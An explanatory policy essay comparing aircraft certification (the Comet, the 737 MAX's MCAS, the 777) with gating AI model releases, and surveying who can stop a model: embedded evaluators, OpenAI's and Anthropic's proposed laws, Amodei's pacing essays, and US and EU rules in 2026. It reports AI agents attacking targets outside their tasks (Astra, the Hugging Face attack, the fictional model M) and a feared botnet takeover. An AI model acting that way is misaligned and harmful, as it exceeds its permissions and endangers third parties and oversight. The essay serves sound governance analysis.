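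Since 1956, British rules have required fatigue tests on a complete cabin that has not been through strength tests. American rules now let a new airliner enter service before its fatigue test is finished, but no aircraft may make more than half as many flights as the test airframe has simulated. This limit rises as the test continues.

### The 737 MAX

Unlike the Comet, which was a new kind of aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX was a revision of a design first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

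MCAS was originally designed to act only at high speed and to move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It could also act repeatedly, and it relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the airflow. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation later found that Boeing had sent the FAA no certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

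The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Regulators have long relied on this practice because manufacturers know their aircraft best, and de Havilland had a similar authorisation for parts of its work. But an international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge it independently.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air plane in Indonesia. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators also found mistakes in maintenance and in the crew's response. The FAA reminded pilots how to deal with this kind of fault but let the 737 MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

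The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS, the plane's automatic nose-down system, to compare both angle-of-attack sensors, to act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never to overpower the pilots. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them, and gives the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who do checks on its behalf.

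The original assessment of MCAS might have been adequate for its original function, but that function later changed. An AI company's approval of a model can become outdated in the same way when the company gives the model a new tool, a longer working time or wider access. A gate protects people only if the system must pass through it again after such a change, and if the reviewers learn about the change.

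### Downer's argument about reliability

Airliners are extremely safe despite these failures, and the test flights do not account for this. The sociologist John Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that manufacturers made airliners reliable by keeping to a stable design and learning from its failures for decades.

To build a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to foresee conditions that might arise once in 10,000 hours, and conditions ten times as rare if the system must be ten times as reliable. The critical systems of a modern airliner fail less than once in a billion hours, and Downer thinks no test or model can capture everything that might happen in that time. Engineers calculated what they could, then removed the remaining faults by studying accidents and near misses.

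This works only if most of the design stays the same, because a lesson about one aircraft has to apply to the next. Manufacturers therefore delayed or gave up promising new materials and technologies. Downer adds that regulators cannot fully enforce such restraint. They can demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a "light modification", but nobody can define the exact boundary between the two, as the 737 MAX illustrates.

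Downer calls an accident "rational" if it results from a mistaken belief that experts had good reason to hold. The Comet accidents seem to fit, since the company and its regulator shared the mistaken belief about pressure tests. By contrast, Downer attributes the 737 MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings.

The Boeing 777 is a partial exception to Downer's argument. The FAA approved it for long twin-engine flights without requiring any earlier service by that model. Boeing had to show that the 777 lacked the design flaws that had troubled earlier aircraft, put it through demanding ground and flight tests, and run a system for finding and correcting problems before and after approval. So testing can replace some of the years in service. But much of what Boeing tested for came from the service history of other aircraft, which supports Downer's point about learning.

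*Why flying is safer than ever* (Clearfield and Tilcsik, 2018) credits good management and design for the improvement in safety, more than new technology or strict government policy. This explanation is compatible with Downer's but places less weight on keeping designs stable. The two are hard to separate using the historical record, because the industry improved its management, tests and knowledge of old designs over the same decades.

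### What this implies for models replaced every few months

If Downer is right, the pace of AI development is a problem even for a company that tests carefully. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer also argues that aviation's methods transfer to other technologies much less easily than people think.

A thousand copies of M running continuously would accumulate 250,000 hours of use in about ten days, but that is too little time for users to become dependent on M, for most attackers to study it, or for engineers to trace an unusual failure to its cause. The copies may also be doing much the same work. An airline needed 12 months at one level before the FAA would normally consider the next, far longer than OpenAI took to go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

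A developer could change the model but keep the same sandbox, permissions and monitor. The developer would then gain experience with these controls across several models, though that experience would not automatically apply to a new one. The FAA approves an aircraft and engine as a combination, because an engine that works well on one aircraft may cause trouble on another. Similarly, a monitor that worked well with one model may miss what a more capable model does.

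The method used for the 777 allows for a new product with no service record, but it gives weaker evidence about an AI model than about an aircraft. An aircraft engineer can often trace an old failure to a particular part and show that the new design does not have it, whereas an AI developer can usually show only that the old behaviour did not recur in its tests. OpenAI did something like this when it turned the Hugging Face attack into a test for Astra, but Astra attacked targets outside its task when the UK AI Security Institute used a different test.

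An AI company that releases a model every few months can copy aviation's record-keeping by documenting every change, but it can't also give each model years of service. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, recommend that AI developers adopt the detailed documentation and outside validation that aviation requires for software. They argue that these requirements have helped innovation in aviation by making it clearer who is liable. On Downer's account, though, manufacturers also gave up innovations to achieve extreme reliability.

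It could, however, base each model's permissions on its experience. A new model would start with short tasks and easily reversible actions, even if it outscored the old one on every test. An older model with a long record could keep the most sensitive work, such as running part of a power grid, as long as its safeguards still held up against current attacks. Customers would sometimes have to use a less capable model for their most important tasks, much as airlines had to fly new twin-engine aircraft on longer routes until the engines had a good enough record to be allowed on the direct one.

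## Who has the authority to stop a model between stages

The company that built a model usually decides whether it moves to the next stage, because no American agency has a power designed to stop AI models. An aviation regulator, by comparison, can refuse an aircraft a certificate or ground a whole fleet. The three main alternatives are for an outside evaluator to examine the model and publish an opinion, for a government to block the release, or for governments to build the model themselves.

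Suppose M, the fictional model from earlier, passes all its developer's tests, and the developer prepares to offer it to fifty partners. An outside team then reports that M attacked computers that were not part of its task in a fifth of simulated runs. The developer thinks the simulation was unrealistic.

| Who has authority | Who sees the evidence | Stages covered | Power | What happens to M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
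| The company alone | Its staff and anyone it invites | All | Full control | The company can dismiss the test and continue |
| The company, advised by an outside evaluator | The evaluator too, and the public in part | Those the company opens to the evaluator | Publishing a disagreement | M can go to partners, but the dispute may become public |
| A government | An agency, mostly through reports from the company and evaluators | Those the law names, usually release | Fines, restrictions or a ban | M waits if the result meets the legal conditions |
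| A public project | Project staff and member governments | All | Full control, as the owner | The project's leaders decide whether to continue |

A company deciding alone has the most evidence and can act fastest. It can stop M during training, before anyone outside knows that M exists. OpenAI gave up a planned product launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But a company can also continue after M fails an outside test, without telling its customers. In Astra's case, the UK AI Security Institute published its worrying results more than three weeks after the release began.

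### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed closer outside checks. He called on every frontier company to give a team of "embedded evaluators" continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Banks already work with resident government supervisors in a similar way.

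In October, Anthropic began giving the AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people from METR received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. METR can publish its findings without permission, but Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built.

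Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of access for evaluators, with only METR in the top tier. Groups in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish freely.

METR soon ran into the limits of this arrangement. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Research methods are especially sensitive, so a report on M's attacks might need fewer redactions. Still, readers of the assessment can't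 check much of the evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

The size of the team is another limitation. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the access but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not delivered everything that "employee-like access" implies, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

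Even so, an embedded team could do much more about M than a group that sees only the finished model. It could read the records of the failed runs, look for the same behaviour in M's work for employees, and find out whether training had rewarded it. That might settle whether the simulation was unrealistic. If the company disagreed with the team and continued, the team could tell the public but could not stop the company.

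### OpenAI's proposal for a federal law

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proposals for American law, eight days apart. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's text and comments on each provision. Khan works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. These evaluations would become compulsory once CAISI had enough experts and equipment. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

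The proposal also includes yearly audits, reports of serious incidents, whistleblower protections and liability for severe harm. Certified assessors would periodically review highly capable internal deployments. Once these rules were in place, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

One advantage is that officials could not keep a product off the market for political reasons or because their agency was short of staff. That concern is reasonable given the suspension of Fable 5, which Anthropic says the government ordered without giving specific details of the security problem.

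Khan mainly objects that an evaluator can't act as a gate unless it can withhold permission. Disclosure and lawsuits may be enough for ordinary harms, but they can't reverse a catastrophe. She also points out that the deadline would make the rule weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

Expanding M to partners would not trigger the compulsory evaluation, which is required only before public release. When the company later wanted to release M to everyone, CAISI could confirm the outside team's result, but the company could publish its disagreement and release M anyway.

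### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes that a government should be able to block a model's release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares this to the FAA's power over aircraft and argues that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. He previously favoured transparency rules because the risks were too unclear for more detailed ones, but he thinks the abilities of Mythos Preview changed that.

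The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps in training) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It addresses biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three risks.

An agency could act in four situations:

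- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

It could then seek fines, require the developer to fix the problem before deploying more covered models, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Fines would rise with repeated violations and the company's worldwide revenue, though the framework gives no amounts.

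| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The most capable ones, with no exact threshold | Those above set levels of training computation and company size |
| Compulsory outside evaluation | By CAISI, before public release | Regularly, by at least one independent evaluator |
| Power over a release | None | Fines, bans and restrictions |
| Effect of an unfinished evaluation | The model can go ahead | The agency can act against the developer |
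| Internal use | Periodic outside assessments | Risk reports must cover internal models that are much riskier than released ones |
| State laws | Congress overrides those on the same risks | Congress overrides them only if the federal law is at least as strong, and then narrowly |

The two plans differ most clearly in how they treat unfinished evaluations. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer can release the model when time runs out, so it has little reason to help a slow evaluator. Anthropic's plan gives the developer a reason to provide time and access, because a rushed review could lead to a ban.

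To prevent misuse of these powers, Anthropic suggests limits that lawmakers could combine. They could require the agency to ask a court for each remedy, or let it act only on the listed violations and not on its own view of the risk. The second limit would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would leave the agency unable to act on a danger that its own experts could see if every evaluator had missed it.

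A ban under these rules would require an evaluator to conclude that M, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe, so M's failed test would not be enough. If the outside team had switched off M's usual safeguards, the company could argue that the test did not show that M posed this risk as deployed. It is also unclear whether the agency could stop M at the partner or internal stage. The framework sometimes uses "deploys" for internal use, but it does not directly say whether a ban would cover such use.

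### Commercial interest and unreliable tests

Both companies have an interest in the rules they propose because they would have to follow them. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that when Anthropic published its framework, it was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court. According to the article, the thresholds would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta.

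Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that large companies want rules that new competitors cannot afford, and asks who would oversee the officials with the power to stop a model. Anthropic's thresholds partly address the concern about competitors, because small companies would not have to comply. But the rules would begin to apply just as a growing company became a serious rival. Khan makes this point when she calls OpenAI's evaluations and audits a "tollbooth". A company's motive is a good reason to look closely at the thresholds and at who pays for the evaluations, though it does not make the company's proposal wrong.

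Payment also affects evaluators' independence, because companies that choose and pay their own evaluators may prefer the least demanding ones. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that a government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Khan asks whether private evaluators are necessary, since there are only about five frontier developers and a government team could assess them directly. That team would still need people with experience at the companies. The FAA had a related problem with the 737 MAX, when it relied on Boeing employees for much of the checking.

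Unreliable tests are a harder problem. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or a model's ability to improve itself, and OpenAI's blueprint leaves CAISI to develop methods with the companies.

If the agency banned every model that failed an outside test, most of its bans could be mistakes. Suppose 5 in every 100 models are dangerous, and the test fails 80% of dangerous models but also 20% of safe ones. Out of 100 models, it would fail 4 dangerous ones and 19 safe ones, so only about 17% of the models that failed would be dangerous.

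If those 23 models take a second, independent test of the same quality, about 3 dangerous and 4 safe ones will fail again. The dangerous share of failing models rises to 46%, but one more dangerous model may get through. With tests this weak, it makes sense to hold a model briefly after one failure while investigators find out why it failed, but a long ban needs stronger evidence. A hold is also less disruptive before M reaches its partners, because nobody outside the company depends on it yet.

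### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei's September essay called for more than evaluators. He had become convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, which he calls "pacing the frontier". He changed his mind because AI was beginning to help build its successors and because agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

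He proposed three steps:

- Companies admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify that each side complies.

Amodei did not ask companies to stop training. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models, so an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom similarly argues that waiting helps most once a system exists.

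OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right", and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. This support did not amount to accepting the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would prevent some misuse, but would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing.

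Alberto recounts that President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China. Others thought the plan was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would avoid having to judge each model, but someone would still have to decide which models it covered, using many of the same unreliable tests.

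### Earlier checks in the November proposal

On 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include powers like those in the June framework but would also apply earlier in development. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. The law would also require embedded evaluators.

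A new model might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop its successor, while researchers study it. This restriction would apply within the expansion stage and depend more on what the model does than on who uses it. During the wait, the model could help employees with ordinary programming but not with training the next model.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this rule, with an exception for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker. It also delayed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The voluntary 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. This may be because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, but it also means Anthropic has not yet tried the longer wait.

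thezvi supports many of the principles but doubts that they would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. The leading companies already test their models, so a law that only required testing would change little. A company could also write a risk report that satisfied the rules without revealing much. In M's case, the law would have to specify what happens after a failed outside test, and who decides whether the company's explanation is good enough.

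### What the law allowed in December 2026

The American government relies mostly on companies' cooperation. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before public release and ruled out compulsory licensing. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised this preference for working with companies over regulating them.

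On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agree to monitor their models during training and deployment, to have an internal team and an outside evaluator check that the controls work, and to have a board committee oversee the process. The accord therefore covers internal use, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common test method and names no common auditor. If M failed an outside test, the board committee would be expected to make sure the company fixed the problem, but no official could force the company to do so.

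The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, and most of their duties begin when they put a model on the European market. Purely internal use generally falls outside these rules. Giving selected European partners commercial access would probably count as putting the model on the market, even if the public could not use it.

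California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report on new models when they deploy them. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Giving a model to partners counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to evaluate or develop it. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation but gives no official the power to refuse a release.

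New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach. Amodei also lists Illinois's SB 315 among the transparency laws Anthropic supported, and according to OpenAI's blueprint, the three laws have requirements in common.

| Rule | Internal use | Partner access | Public release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June | Not its main target | Not its main target | Voluntary examination beforehand | None |
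| White House accord | Voluntary monitoring and audits | The same | The same | None |
| EU AI Act | Generally not covered | Probably covered if commercial | Covered | Restriction or withdrawal in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Risk summaries for the state | Usually counts as deployment | Public reports | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Public reports | None |
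| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably limited to disclosure | Probably limited to disclosure | Disclosure | None, as a transparency law |

The penalties also differ in size. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, while a single violation in California would cost at most $1 million. The EU fine could outweigh the profit from releasing a model early, but the California fine probably could not.

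Yet the American government did stop models in June 2026, when it applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to cut off access for the public, its partners and some of its own staff. In practice, the order reached further than any of the rules in the table. But export law deals with who may receive a technology, so the government and Anthropic had no agreed test of whether the models were safe and no clear condition for restoring access. A law written for stopping unsafe models could provide both, which is a reason to support one even for people who worry about government power.

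Congress may reconsider who has the authority to stop a model between stages. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for legislation, though the White House may resist.

### A public project that begins with a pilot

Governments could also own the model from the start. In one version, a group of allied countries would set up a project with private companies, which would provide engineers and computing equipment. The project would begin with a small pilot and grow only if the pilot succeeded.

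For example, five governments might pay for one secure data centre and a model that finds flaws in public software. Before training began, they would agree on the conditions for expansion. They might require the model to stay within its permissions in tests by two outside groups, the data centre to withstand trained attackers, and every member to receive the same safety records. If the pilot met these conditions, the members could add computing power, new uses or more countries. Otherwise, they would repair or close it.

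This arrangement gives governments evidence from the prototype stage, which most current laws do not provide. A project that does not depend on sales also has less reason to release a model early. If M belonged to such a project, the project's leaders could keep M in the pilot for six months without losing customers.

But governments also have reasons to ignore bad news. Ministers who have promised a national success may dislike delay as much as investors do, and the military may want a capable model before it is safe. The American reactor programme of 2025–2026, for example, had a deadline tied to a national anniversary. Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A public AI project would need to separate promotion from regulation by giving an outside body the power to stop M even if the project's leaders wanted to continue.

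The pilot also has to come before the large commitments. In the 1960s, electricity companies ordered big reactors before they had learned much from the demonstration plants. If the allied governments ordered five more data centres during the pilot, they would find it much harder to act on a poor result. Even a successful pilot might leave the hardest political questions unanswered. Five countries can agree to share a tool for repairing software and still disagree about who should control a model that could be used as a weapon.

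### How competition affects each arrangement

A company deciding alone loses ground to its competitors every week it waits. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. M's developer would therefore be under pressure to decide that the outside test was unrealistic.

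Evaluators reduce this pressure only if rivals have them too. Otherwise, the most open company attracts the most criticism, and customers may think a more secretive competitor is safer. If every company has evaluators, they can also confirm that a rival has stopped, which makes it easier for companies to wait together. Companies that privately agree to slow down could still break competition law, which is one reason Amodei wants governments involved.

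A national law removes much of the disadvantage at home because every large developer has to follow it, but it does less about foreign rivals. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a 90-day wait delayed all progress by 90 days, it would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. The real loss should be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models, but each new model would bring another wait. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei proposes preserving the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft of models. That may allow more time for safety work, but it also makes Chinese officials more likely to see the plan as an attempt to keep China behind.

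A public project replaces some of the competition between companies with cooperation, but countries outside it may see it as a weapons programme and hurry to build their own. Inviting those countries to inspect the project could help, although their inspectors might learn how to copy the model. Embedded evaluators could confirm that M was on hold, but a rival government would have little reason to believe six people from an American non-profit unless it could also send its own evaluators, which would create the same risk of copying.
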